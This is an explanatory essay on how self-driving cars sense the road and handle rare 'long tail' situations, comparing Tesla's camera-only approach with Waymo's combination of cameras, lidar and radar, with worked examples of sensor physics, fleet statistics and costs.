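# Sensors, lidar and the long tail: can self-driving cars handle rare situations?

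## How self-driving cars sense the road, and what the long tail is

In a self-driving car, a computer does the driving. Sensors measure the surroundings, software uses the measurements to decide where the car should go, and motors turn the wheels and apply the brakes. *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Andrew Miller's history of the field's debate over sensors, starts the modern story in 1994, when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted two Mercedes sedans with cameras and computers that could hold a lane on European motorways at up to 130 kilometres an hour. Google began a self-driving project in 2009 and later turned it into Waymo, which now carries passengers in several American cities with nobody behind the wheel. Tesla has pursued the same goal with a different technical approach. Both companies' cars cope with ordinary traffic. The dispute is over situations so unusual that the developers never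 prepared the car for them.

### Who is driving, and where

People use "self-driving" both for systems that a human driver must supervise and for systems that do all the driving. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the field's engineering standard, separates the two with six levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5. A Level 1 system controls either the steering or the speed, and a Level 2 system controls both. At these two levels, usually called driver assistance, a human driver must watch the road throughout and correct the system's mistakes. From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving. A Level 3 system may still ask a person in the car to take over, but it must keep driving for at least several seconds after asking. A Level 4 system can't rely on a person to take over, so if something breaks, it must bring the car to a stable stop by itself. Level 5 is Level 4 with no restriction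 on place or conditions.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, summarizes the levels of driving automation for car buyers as "You Drive, You Monitor" and "System Drives, You Ride". It says every vehicle on sale in the country needs the driver's full attention. That includes Tesla's, whose Full Self-Driving feature has had the word "Supervised" in its name since early 2024. Tesla also launched a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. Waymo's cars operate at Level 4. An attentive driver can step in when a driver assistance system fails in a rare situation, but a driverless car has to deal with it without anyone on board taking over.

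A Level 4 car drives itself only within its operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds and weather in which its developer allows it to run. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Limits that narrow rule out many rare situations, but not all, because conditions can change during a trip, such as when rain starts or the lane markings disappear for half a mile. Under the SAE standard, the system must determine when such a change is serious enough to stop driving, and it can get this wrong.

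### From sensing to steering

Waymo describes its system as a sequence of mapping, perceiving, predicting and planning. The car first finds its position by matching its sensor readings against a detailed map the company made beforehand. Its software then identifies nearby objects, such as pedestrians, cyclists, lorries, traffic lights and road works, and estimates several paths each moving object might take. Finally, it chooses the car's path, lane and speed, and controls the steering and brakes to follow them.

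Errors can enter at any step in the chain. The map may be out of date because a road crew set up a detour that morning. A sensor measurement may be missing or false, as when low sun washes out a camera image. Even when the measurements are sound, the software may label an object wrongly or too vaguely to be useful. SAE International describes a Level 4 car that detects an object in its lane, apparently too large to drive over, and stops. A member of staff in a distant centre looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. This is called remote assistance; the person advises, and the car still does the driving. In this case the sensors detected the bag, but the software failed to recognise it as an object that would give way.

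Prediction can fail even when the software has labelled every object correctly, for example if it expects a cyclist to ride straight and the cyclist swerves round a pothole. Planning can fail even when perception and prediction are both right. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. The lane past it may be clear, so a planner that considered only free space would drive by the flames. To turn round instead, the car needs some understanding of what a fire is. Waymo uses a vision-language model for this, a network trained on both images and text, which passes a hint to the faster software that drives the car. The company acknowledges in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that such models are too slow, and too weak in spatial awareness, to control the car themselves.

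Newer designs separate the steps less clearly. An end-to-end model is one neural network trained to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. Tesla uses this design, and Miller complains that when such a car brakes, nobody can be certain whether it responded to the red light or to some irrelevant pattern in the image. Waymo also trains its components jointly, but its model produces intermediate results, such as a list of objects, and a separate program checks each planned path before the car follows it. A pure end-to-end design still has to get every step right but offers no easy way to find out which one failed, so crash investigators may struggle to establish whether the network missed an object or misjudged it.

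### What a camera, a lidar and a radar measure

A camera records colour, texture and lettering, so it is the sensor a car uses to read signs and tell a red light from a green one. It does not measure distance. Software estimates that by comparing either two cameras' views of the same object or successive frames as the car moves. A near object shifts more between the images than a far one, and at long range the shift becomes too small for a good estimate. Comparing frames also takes time. Dickmanns's sedans needed several frames to locate another vehicle, which made them dangerous whenever somebody cut in at motorway speed. Cameras and software have improved greatly since, and Tesla estimates that its cars can detect other vehicles about 250 metres ahead. But a camera still depends on the available light, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues,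 2026) lists glare, low sun, condensation, raindrops on the lens and fog among the things that degrade its image.

A lidar supplies its own light. It fires a laser pulse, waits for the reflection and times the gap. Light travels at 299,792,458 metres a second. If an object stands 100 metres away, the pulse covers 200 metres, out and back, and takes

200 ÷ 299,792,458 ≈ 0.000000667 seconds,

or 667 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The sensor runs the sum the other way: it multiplies the measured time by the speed of light and halves the result. A timing error of a single nanosecond would misplace the object by 15 centimetres. Waymo (2026) wants accuracy on the scale of centimetres beside pedestrians and opening car doors, and one centimetre corresponds to about 67 trillionths of a second. During those 667 nanoseconds a car at motorway speed moves roughly a fiftieth of a millimetre, so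 the reading is as good as instantaneous, with no need to wait for a second frame. Millions of pulses in all directions build up a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots, and they do so equally well at midnight. (Some lidars infer distance from a shift in the light's frequency instead of from the delay.)

Lidar also has limitations. *AD²* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving software, lists gaps between the layers of the scan and poor detection of dark and mirror-like objects, which send little light back to the sensor. Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses and shorten the range. A point cloud records shape but not colour or lettering, so it would show the height and width of the empty bag but not whether it was made of paper or concrete.

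A radar works on a similar principle with radio waves, in cars typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz. It measures distance and direction, and also measures speed directly, because the echo from an approaching object returns at a slightly higher frequency. Darkness doesn't affect it, and bad weather has little effect. *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (2025) notes that radar points are sparser than lidar points and trace the outline of an object badly. This weakness varies with the hardware, as Waymo describes its latest imaging radar as producing dense maps. Metal returns a strong echo, while wood is nearly transparent to radar. In highly reflective surroundings, an echo may reach the sensor indirectly, for instance off a wall, and the radar then detects a "ghost target", an obstacle where the road is empty.

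Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Waymo (2021) gives an example from San Francisco in which a camera detects a stop sign and lidar helps determine whether it is a real sign or a reflection in a shop window. Fusion also adds a source of error that a single sensor does not have, because the software must know exactly how the sensors are positioned relative to one another. Vibration and heat shift that alignment over time, until the camera and lidar place the same pedestrian in slightly different spots. Possenti and colleagues treat these calibration faults as a separate class, alongside broken hardware, bad weather and buggy sensor software, with a fifth class for combinations of these.

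### Edge cases and the long tail

Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, defines an edge case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as anything missing from or under-represented in a system's training data, even if it seems ordinary to people. His team once examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rainy days nor construction zones, where such clothing is common. Gaps can also lie between two familiar conditions. A system trained on dry roads and wet roads may have no suitable response to a damp one, and may arbitrarily treat it as either.

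Some of the hardest edge cases involve only familiar objects. For example, a person may be standing with a hand on the pole of a stop sign, and any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is probably a pedestrian, and the car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and drive on. If the pole is loose, the person is a construction worker, and the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The two scenes look nearly the same. A high-visibility vest, visible road works or a map of permanent signs can help the car tell them apart, but the vest may be missing, the road works may be round the corner and the map may be wrong.

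Combinations like this are why there are so many edge cases. To oversimplify, suppose that only fifty features of a scene mattered and that each was either present or absent. There would be 1,225 ways to choose two of them, 19,600 ways to choose three, and more than two million ways to choose five. Most of those combinations would call for no special behaviour, but nobody has a list of the ones that do.

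Koopman stretches the definition by arguing that any mistake by a car without an equipment defect shows, by definition, that the car had met an edge case. Taken literally, this makes the term useless as an explanation, because every such mistake would count as proof that an edge case caused it. The claim also fits poorly with Koopman's own observation that extra training on a known problem sometimes fails to fix it. The definition is more useful before a mistake happens, when engineers can use it to look for gaps in their data rather than for situations that seem strange to them.

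The long tail is the very large set of these situations, each improbable, that together come up too often to ignore. Koopman compares the problem to learning about the Powerball lottery from a sample of tickets. The odds of the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so a sample of a million tickets has about one chance in 292 of containing a winner. Anyone who studied only the sample would almost certainly conclude that there was no grand prize, even though the prize is the most important fact about the lottery. Severe crashes are likewise very rare per mile and matter more than anything else in the data.

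Rarity per mile is also a poor guide to how often a fleet will meet something. Waymo (2026) reported in March that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. A situation that occurs once in a million miles therefore reaches that fleet about

4,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 4 times a week,

or some two hundred times a year. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would wait about 83 years for it. Now suppose there are a thousand different situations, each a hundred times rarer, at once in 100 million miles. The fleet would meet any particular one of them about twice a year, and would meet one or another of them 40 times a week.

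A bigger fleet does not make each mile more dangerous, and human drivers covering the same distance would meet the same rare situations. The risk depends on how often the driver, human or machine, mishandles them. As an invented example, suppose a common situation arises every 10,000 miles and the car mishandles one in 100,000 of them, while a rare one arises every million miles and the car mishandles one in twenty. Over 4 million miles, the common situation produces 0.004 errors on average and the rare one 0.2, fifty times as many. Even if a car is nearly flawless in everyday traffic, most of its remaining risk can come from events that very few individual drivers will ever see.

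### Three positions

Tesla holds that cameras and a neural network trained on enough varied driving will handle rare events, because people drive by sight and roads are designed for it. It removed radar from its cars in 2021 and 2022. Waymo holds that cars also need lidar and radar, since each sensor works in conditions where another fails. Others, including Koopman, do not expect more sensors or computing to solve the problem in the foreseeable future, because the world keeps producing situations that no training set contains.

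They disagree about whether rare failures come from not detecting something or from misunderstanding it. If glare hides a road worker from the cameras, a second kind of sensor might still detect the worker. If every sensor detects the worker but the software mistakes the worker's handheld sign for a permanent one, another sensor that detects the worker wouldn't help.

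## The case for cameras and large-scale learning

Tesla made its fullest case for cameras on 22 April 2019, at its Autonomy Day event. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said that lidar was "a fool's errand" and that anyone relying on it was doomed. Andrej Karpathy, then head of Tesla's AI work, gave the reasoning in remarks that Miller quotes at length. Everyone present had driven there using eyes and a brain, he said, and "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes." Road authorities also design signs, traffic lights and painted lines for human eyes, using colour, shape and lettering, so a car needs excellent vision whatever other sensors it carries. Once it has that, Musk said in remarks recorded in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), lidar is "worthless".

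Karpathy also complained that lidar hides how much work remains. In Packt's fuller quotation, he said lidar "sidesteps the fundamental problems", above all visual recognition, while giving "really fast demos". A team with lidar gets accurate distances from the first day, so its car can soon follow a road without hitting things. But the car still cannot tell an empty bag from a block of concrete, a harder problem that lidar does little to solve. Tesla is betting that rare situations are mostly hard to understand rather than hard to detect, and that camera images already contain the evidence needed to understand them.

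Musk did not object to every sensor that sends out its own signal. Musk had led the development of a lidar that SpaceX uses for docking at the space station, and said in 2019 that a car emitting a signal should choose one that gets through what blocks visible light, as radar does. (Musk described lidar as working in visible light. Car lidars mostly use near-infrared, but fog scatters that in much the same way, so the point survives.)

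Two years later Tesla began removing the radar as well, and in 2022 it started on the ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances when parking. According to technical notes that kvynlim published online, Karpathy justified dropping radar at a 2021 conference by reporting that cameras alone had beaten cameras plus radar on both precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported objects that are really there, and recall is the share of real objects that the system reports. Tesla compared cameras only with its own earlier mix of cameras and radar, so the result is little evidence about a good imaging radar and no evidence about lidar. Miller reports that a high-resolution radar quietly returned in some cars in late 2023. If so, Tesla does not count it as part of the driving system. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the company's AI software, told investors in July 2026 that it had achieved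 "safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. But 380,000 miles is far too few to show much about events that occur once in several million miles.

### Eyes and cameras

People drive by sight, which shows that light from the surroundings gives enough information to a driver with a human brain. This argument applies to a car only if its cameras collect about as much information as eyes do and its computer uses that information about as well as a brain does.

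Cameras compare fairly well with human eyes on sharpness. Tesla's current cameras produce 5-megapixel images, which are about 2,600 pixels wide at ordinary proportions. That gives 52 pixels per degree with a lens covering 50 degrees and 22 with a wide lens covering 120 degrees. A person with normal sight resolves roughly 60 points per degree, but only in a small central patch of their view, so their eyes must keep moving. A car that combines narrow and wide lenses can therefore come close to good human eyesight straight ahead while watching every other direction, which no driver can do.

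Comparing cameras with the eye is more complicated for contrast. The eye can handle a brightness ratio of roughly 10,000 to 1 at a single glance, and a far wider range as it adapts over seconds or minutes. Makers of camera chips for cars advertise around 120 decibels, or a million to one. The chips generally reach such figures by combining exposures of different lengths or sensitivities, which can smear moving objects if the exposures happen at different moments. When low sun hits a dirty lens, the light also scatters over the whole image and hides whatever was in the dark parts. Miller gives the advantage in very low light to the eye, which has separate receptor cells for night vision.

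A driver with the sun in their eyes can lower the visor or move their head, but a car's cameras are fixed in place. If glare obscures one camera's view, the car can use another camera with an overlapping view, or slow down. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's software reliably recognises when it needs to do so.

Miller adds that people also hear sirens and feel tyres losing their grip, so they don't drive by vision alone. This is a weak objection to Tesla, since microphones and wheel-speed sensors are cheap and nobody proposes lidar as a substitute for hearing. Miller's better objection is that people drive badly, so matching them is a poor goal. Tesla's supporters can answer that people crash largely because they are distracted, tired, drunk or going too fast, and that a machine with equal eyesight and none of those habits would do much better. That answer covers many crashes, but not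 one involving a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road, whom even an attentive driver may miss and a lidar may detect.

The brain is the hardest part of a human driver to replace. Tesla needs software that works out distance, recognises free space and decides what to do.

### Distance and occupied space

The shift of an object between two cameras' images gives its distance by a short formula. If *f* is the focal length measured in pixels, *B* the gap between the cameras and *d* the shift in pixels, the distance is

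*Z* = *f* × *B* ÷ *d*.

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a gap of 20 centimetres, chosen for easy arithmetic, an object 20 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between the two images, and an object 100 metres away shifts by 4. If the software measures each shift half a pixel too small, it puts the near object at 20.5 metres, which is harmless, and the far one at 114 metres. The error grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the range makes it about four times as large.

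Software can also estimate distance by comparing successive frames from one camera. With the same lens, a stationary lorry 2.5 metres wide and 100 metres ahead is 50 pixels wide in the image. A car moving at 30 metres a second covers 3 metres in the next tenth of a second, and the lorry's image grows by about 3%, to about 51.5 pixels. The software can calculate the distance from this growth and how far the car has moved. But a half-pixel error in measuring the growth could give a distance anywhere from about 76 to 146 metres, so the software has to track the lorry for longer to get a reliable estimate.

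If the lorry is moving too, its growth in the image no longer gives its distance, but it still gives the time to collision. Something that grows 3% in a tenth of a second is about 0.1 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 3.3 seconds away at the current closing speed. That time is often more useful than the distance for deciding whether to brake.

Neural networks can also estimate distance from a single image, using cues such as the usual size of a car or the point where its tyres meet the road. The Drive reported that Karpathy described a self-supervised training method that produces something close to a lidar point cloud from camera images. In the usual version of such training, the network estimates a distance for every pixel in a frame. The software uses those estimates and the car's own movement to predict the next frame, then compares its prediction with the frame the camera took. Where the two differ, the estimate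 was probably wrong, and the training adjusts the network. This training requires no human labelling and no lidar on the cars.

This method can also fail in rare cases. A network that relies on familiar sizes can misjudge the distance to an object of unfamiliar size, such as a very small trailer or a picture of a car on the back of a van. Comparing images from different cameras or successive frames doesn't depend on recognising the object, but it is weakest at long range, where the network's estimate matters most. Lidar measures distance equally well whether or not the object is familiar.

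Occupancy prediction, which Elluswamy discussed in a 2023 keynote at a workshop on autonomous driving, addresses part of the problem. The network divides the space around the car into small boxes and estimates how likely each one is to contain something solid. An older detector that could recognise only cars, lorries, pedestrians and a few dozen other classes might miss an overturned boat entirely. An occupancy network only has to mark the boxes the boat fills, without identifying it. The training labels can come from the recordings themselves. A car that has driven past the boat has filmed it from close by and from several sides, so software can reconstruct the scene and label the earlier frames, in which the boat was small and blurred.

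Tesla's cars no longer plan their route from such a map, because an end-to-end model now does the driving. In an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy said that engineers can still have the model output occupancy, traffic lights, road edges or a plain-language explanation to check it, but that these outputs are auxiliary. This partly answers Miller's complaint that nobody can look inside such a system, but the network could still mark a boat correctly in its occupancy output and steer towards it.

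### Learning to drive from the fleet

Engineers train an end-to-end model on recordings of people driving, which include the video from all the cameras, the car's speed and the planned route. The network receives the data up to a given moment and produces a steering angle and an acceleration. The training program compares these with what the driver did next, calculates how each of the network's weights contributed to the difference, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous number of recordings.

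Elluswamy gave several reasons for preferring this to separate programs for perception and planning. One is that much of driving depends on taste and judgement that engineers can't easily write down. In one clip, a Tesla with a long, clear view of the road crosses into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to driving through a puddle and another to using the wrong side of the road. In another clip, a car waits for the last of several chickens to cross, and in a third, a car meets some geese that are standing still, reverses and goes round them. The clips suit Tesla's case because detecting the geese didn't require lidar. Tesla also chose the clips, so they show what the software can do but not how often it gets such scenes wrong.

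Elluswamy acknowledged the difficulty. Eight cameras at 5 megapixels produce 40 million pixels per frame. At an assumed 30 frames a second, half a minute comes to 36 billion pixels, which Elluswamy put at about two billion tokens, the units a network processes. The network has to reduce these to roughly two numbers. With so much input, it can easily learn patterns that fit the recordings but are unrelated to why the driver acted. For example, it might learn to brake for the brake lights ahead and pay too little attention to the shrinking gap. Varied data is the main defence, because a false pattern that holds on ordinary roads will often fail in unusual situations.

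Tesla gets the variety from its customers, whose cars yield what Elluswamy described as 500 years of driving. The company could not store it all, so the cars use triggers to pick out the useful moments. Some triggers are fixed rules, and others are small networks that look for one kind of scene. A more general method compares what the driving network predicted with what happened. Musk said in 2019, according to CleanTechnica, that the network does this even while a person is driving, an arrangement known as shadow mode. In Karpathy's "data engine," engineers repeatedly find a situation the system handles badly, collect similar ones from the fleet, retrain the network and send it back to the cars.

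By Miller's figures, Tesla had gathered over a billion miles in 2019 and Waymo about 10 million. A situation that arises once in a million miles would have turned up about 1,000 times in Tesla's data and 10 times in Waymo's. Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, but Tesla's argument from scale was strong, and it still is for events that a fleet can recognise. Its weakness is that a fleet can miss events nobody thought to look for, since a small network that looks for deer won't necessarily save a clip of a kangaroo. Comparing the network's predictions with what happened depends less on foresight, but it will miss cases in which the network and the human driver both failed to notice the danger and no harm followed.

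Copying drivers also has a limit that more recordings don't remove. A network can predict a person's next move very well and still drive badly, because its own small errors carry it into positions the person was never in. To test for this, Tesla trained a second network to generate video of what all eight cameras would show after any given action. Engineers can run the two networks together for minutes. They can replay a year-old failure with newer software, or make a car cut across the road in an otherwise unchanged scene. At Tesla's Autonomy Day in 2019, Musk said that the real world has "millions of corner cases" and that nobody could simulate it accurately, New Atlas reported. Tesla's simulator does more than Musk thought possible then, but it also learned from fleet recordings and has the least data on situations they rarely show.

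Tesla's main rival, Waymo, also trains its components jointly, so large-scale learning no longer separates the two companies. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo's system would be much like Tesla's without the component that fuses lidar and camera data into precisely located objects. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single undivided network makes it easy to start but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy. Tesla disagrees, and its robotaxis currently drive a small fraction of the distance Waymo's do.

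### What the sensors cost

Miller estimates that in 2019 a Waymo might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computing, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car. Musk said at the time that a whole Model 3 robotaxi cost under $38,000. Tesla could put cheap equipment in every car it sold, and it expected more cars to bring in more data, which would improve the software and sell more cars. Musk also likes to leave parts out on principle, since a missing part costs nothing and can't break. Without lidar and radar, the software doesn't have to resolve conflicting readings from different kinds of sensors.

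The price gap has narrowed a great deal. An early car lidar from the American firm Velodyne cost more than $75,000 in 2007, and by 2020 the company was offering units for around $500 each in volume. The cheaper units were simpler, and a car needs several to cover every direction. Even so, Miller cites industry projections that a full set of sensors, with several lidars, might add only $2,000 to $3,000 per car by 2030.

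The economic argument for cameras now applies mostly to private cars. Over a working life of 300,000 miles, $100,000 of equipment costs a robotaxi company 33 cents a mile, and $3,000 of equipment costs it one cent. At $3,000, cost is a poor reason to leave lidar off a robotaxi. But a carmaker selling to the public would spend $10 billion to fit $2,500 of equipment to 4 million cars, much of it for buyers who never pay for self-driving software.

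Some carmakers have dropped lidar while others have added it. XPeng, a Chinese company that had sold cars with lidar since 2021, left it off its P7+ in late 2024 and off the revised G6 and G9 in 2025, though it kept radar. Volvo dropped lidar from its EX90 for the 2026 model year and blamed its supplier, Luminar, which filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025. That same month Rivian, an American electric carmaker, announced that it would add lidar to its R2 from late 2026. These decisions are not strong evidence about driverless cars, because Volvo's depended on a supplier and most of these models have a human driver who is supposed to catch whatever the sensors miss. Mobileye, which sells camera-based driver assistance to dozens of carmakers, adds lidar for robotaxis.

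### The computers in Tesla's cars

Tesla told buyers in 2016 that every car it was making had "full self-driving hardware", Electrek (2026) notes, and for years it sold its Full Self-Driving package on that basis for as much as $15,000. In 2019 it began fitting a computer of its own design, Hardware 3 (HW3). Musk first conceded that HW3 was not enough in January 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla*. Quartz (2026) reported that in April 2026 he said about 4 million cars would need new computers and cameras before they could drive unsupervised.

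Musk named memory bandwidth as a key obstacle, meaning the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. A neural network's weights usually sit in that memory, and the chip has to read them each time it processes a new set of images. Tesla rated HW3 at 68 gigabytes a second per chip and its successor, AI4, at 224. On 3 December 2026 Musk told Tesla's shareholders that HW3 really achieves only about an eighth of AI4's figure, where the designers had planned for a third. Musk blamed a fault in a controller that Tesla had licensed from another company, as WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) relates from Electrek's report of the meeting. An eighth of 224 is 28 gigabytes a second. If the car makes 30 decisions a second, each chip can read

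28 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.9 gigabytes

per decision, against 2.3 at the rated speed and 7.5 on AI4. Leaving aside what the chip can hold in its own small built-in memory, that is a ceiling on the size of the network. HW3 cars accordingly run a reduced version of the software, called v14 Lite, while AI4 cars run v15.

Until then, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) notes, Tesla had blamed HW3's shortcomings on underestimating how much computing self-driving would need. The fault explains why the chip fell short of its specification, but not why Tesla thought the specification was sufficient. Owners of AI4 cars, which don't have the fault, still have to supervise them. AI4 may run short of computing capacity too. Electrek (2026) reported plans in April for an AI4 Plus with 64 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, which suggests that Tesla's engineers find the present amount tight. At the December meeting,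 Musk offered HW3 owners who had bought Full Self-Driving an unspecified discount on a new car, but didn't announce replacement computers.

None of this shows that cameras are insufficient, since a car with lidar also needs a computer large enough for its network. It does show that Tesla has publicly misjudged for years how much computing its approach requires. Tesla has also retreated on two other points from Autonomy Day. Musk said then that a company whose cars can drive themselves only within a fixed zone, or geofence, doesn't have real self-driving. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that customers' cars will at first drive unsupervised only within such zones. Musk also called dependence on detailed maps brittle. A day after the first report, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps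 for FSD* that Tesla was building its own maps to correct mistakes over speed limits and parking.

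## The case for combining cameras, lidar and radar

Waymo accepts Tesla's starting point, that people drive by sight. Dolgov, its co-chief executive, said so in a talk at Y Combinator's Startup School. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) described the talk in detail in early August. Dolgov called cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go" for a driver assistance product, or for a car that drives roughly as well as a person. But Waymo wants a car that drives much better than a person, and he said that for this goal weak sensing gives "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

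### Why the curve would flatten

Dolgov's argument concerns the mistakes that remain once the software has become very good. As an invented example, suppose a camera-only car makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles because its software misjudges what the cameras recorded, and one more because the images contain no usable trace of the hazard. Each round of training cuts the software's mistakes tenfold and leaves the other kind alone. The total then falls from 101 to 11, to 2, to 1.1 and to 1.01. Anyone who extrapolated from the first round would expect about 0.13 mistakes per million miles after the third, and the real figure would be more than eight times higher. Dolgov warned against this error, which leads a company to pick the technology with the best early demonstration and then get stuck. (Dolgov also argued that each further step in reliability takes about ten times the effort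 of the last, which would slow progress with any set of sensors.)

Dolgov gave no figure for where the camera-only curve levels off, and the whole dispute depends on that figure. The limit matters a great deal if cameras miss something dangerous once in a million miles, but other problems will dominate if they miss it once in a billion. A camera-only car can also lower its limit by slowing down whenever its images are poor, though trips will take longer.

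The argument also depends on how safe the car has to be. Dolgov claimed that cameras alone cannot support strongly superhuman driving. Electrek takes this to mean, more broadly, that they are not good enough for driving with nobody behind the wheel. A regulator who only required a driverless car to be as safe as a careful person could accept Dolgov's claim and still approve a car with only cameras.

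Waymo has some experimental support for its view. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the software on its cars, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo's models were far worse at detecting their surroundings when trained without one or more kinds of sensor. Thirumalai gave no numbers, and the models came from engineers who had spent years designing for all three sensors. Tesla's 2021 comparison of cameras with and without radar has a similar weakness that could favor cameras alone, since each company tested the other's approach with its own equipment.

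### The sensors on the car

Waymo's sixth-generation hardware has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and external microphones. Waymo (2024) says the sensors' fields of view overlap all around the vehicle, up to 500 metres away. The fifth generation, fitted to Jaguar I-Paces, had 29 cameras, 5 lidars and 6 radars, according to the news site 9to5Google. In February 2026 Waymo announced that it would begin driverless operation with the new hardware on the Ojai, a vehicle designed around passengers instead of a driver.

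The number of cameras fell by more than half because the new ones are much sharper, producing 17-megapixel images. If all 13 have that resolution, a Waymo collects about 220 million pixels each time its cameras take a picture, compared with 40 million for a Tesla. So Waymo's car has better cameras as well as lidar. Karpathy's complaint that lidar lets a team put off the hard work on vision is therefore less persuasive against Waymo today.

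Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* gives the fifth-generation lidar a range of 300 metres, while the cameras can identify pedestrians and stop signs more than 500 metres away. At 400 metres, therefore, that car had to rely on its cameras and radars. The lidar's shorter range matters little for emergency braking. A car travelling at 30 metres a second needs 75 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, or 150 metres on a slippery road that allows only half that deceleration. Both distances are well within the lidar's range.

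The new lidars are meant to fix some of the old ones' faults. Road signs have a coating that reflects light strongly, and the echo can distort the point cloud around the sign. Waymo says it has reduced this distortion and improved the lidar's performance in the spray that lorries throw up on wet freeways. Several short-range lidars cover the same areas as the cameras, so the software can add lidar distances to the objects it detects in the images.

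Any sensor is useless when something covers it. Dolgov said that a single leaf can stop a robot completely, and showed a clip of a Waymo that had caught a tree branch its wipers could not remove. The car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. The clip is evidence for overlapping coverage in general, since an extra camera pointing the same way might have worked as well as a lidar. A different kind of sensor matters more when a single condition, such as darkness, degrades every camera at once.

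The hardware has become cheaper with each generation. Dolgov said on the Cheeky Pint podcast in March 2026 that the sixth generation costs a fraction of the fifth and is comparable to a high-end driver assistance system. An ordinary car radar now costs tens of dollars, though imaging radars cost more. Electrek has heard that a complete vehicle, with sensors and computers, will soon cost Waymo around $60,000, and puts Tesla's cost advantage at about $20,000 a car. Over 300,000 miles, that difference is roughly 7 cents a mile.

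### How the readings become one estimate

Waymo gives each kind of sensor its own encoder, a neural network that converts raw readings into a compact set of numbers. A larger network combines the encoders' outputs into a single estimate of the surroundings. Dolgov said on Cheeky Pint that the car does not make separate estimates from the cameras, lidar and radar and then compare them. At Startup School, he said that the sensors are "not backups to each other".

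Joint estimation can use evidence that separate detectors would throw away. Suppose the chance that a pedestrian is standing at some dark spot by the road is 10% before the car takes any readings, which is odds of 1 to 9. A faint shape in the camera image is six times likelier if somebody is there, so it raises the odds to 6 to 9, or 40%. A few stray lidar points are also six times likelier if somebody is there, so they too would raise the chance to 40% on their own. If each detector reports a pedestrian only above 50%, neither reports anything, and comparing their reports finds nothing. A network that multiplies the two pieces of evidence gets odds of 36 to 9, or 80%, and the car slows down. (The multiplication is valid only if the two sensors' errors are unrelated.)

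Dolgov described a case in San Francisco where a bus had stopped partly across the lane. As a Waymo edged round it, the software detected a pedestrian on the far side. The car slowed and moved wider before a person walked out from behind the bus. Dolgov at first suspected noise or coincidence, since no sensor on the car can measure through a bus. The engineers found that pulses from the lidars on the car's sides had passed under the bus and returned a weak, noisy trace of moving feet. The model had identified the trace as a probable pedestrian and predicted where the person would go.

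A camera-only car could not have detected the person, because reflections and passengers blocked the view through the bus windows. It could still have avoided the collision by slowing down beside the bus, as careful drivers do because people often step out from behind stopped buses. A network could learn this habit from recordings. But without lidar to detect a hidden person, as the Waymo did, the car would have to be cautious around every stopped bus.

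The clearest example in the August talk was a dust storm in Phoenix, where the camera image showed almost nothing but the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. Dolgov also showed people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. The problem in these cases is detection, so better reasoning about the images would not help much. Axios quotes Thirumalai making the same point: "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much".

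Waymo chose these clips, and the dust storm does not show that lidar always outperforms cameras when the air is full of particles. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that a laser may degrade more or less than a camera in fog, depending on the size of the particles. He said radar can still return good readings from cars on a freeway that the cameras cannot see. The case for extra sensors in bad weather therefore rests at least as much on radar as on lidar.

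### What Waymo adds after sensing

The first of ten lessons that Waymo drew from its first 200 million driverless miles is about sensors, but most of the others are about software, simulation and testing. Waymo doesn't expect lidar to interpret unfamiliar scenes.

The car uses its slow vision-language model for that. Waymo trained this model with Google's Gemini, and it also interprets scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a crash. According to Waymo, the model works from camera data. Waymo therefore relies on cameras and large-scale learning for the problem Tesla considers hardest, and lidar gives it little advantage there.

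The slow model and the fast one, which fuses the sensor data, both feed a third network that predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. A separate safety layer then checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that would break them or risk a collision. It can catch a bad plan, such as a turn across a cyclist's path, but may be less useful when the car has failed to detect the cyclist. Waymo says this checking is possible because the main model produces a list of objects, signs and road features. Unless the safety layer also has its own access to the sensor data, it would not account for a cyclist who isn't on that list.

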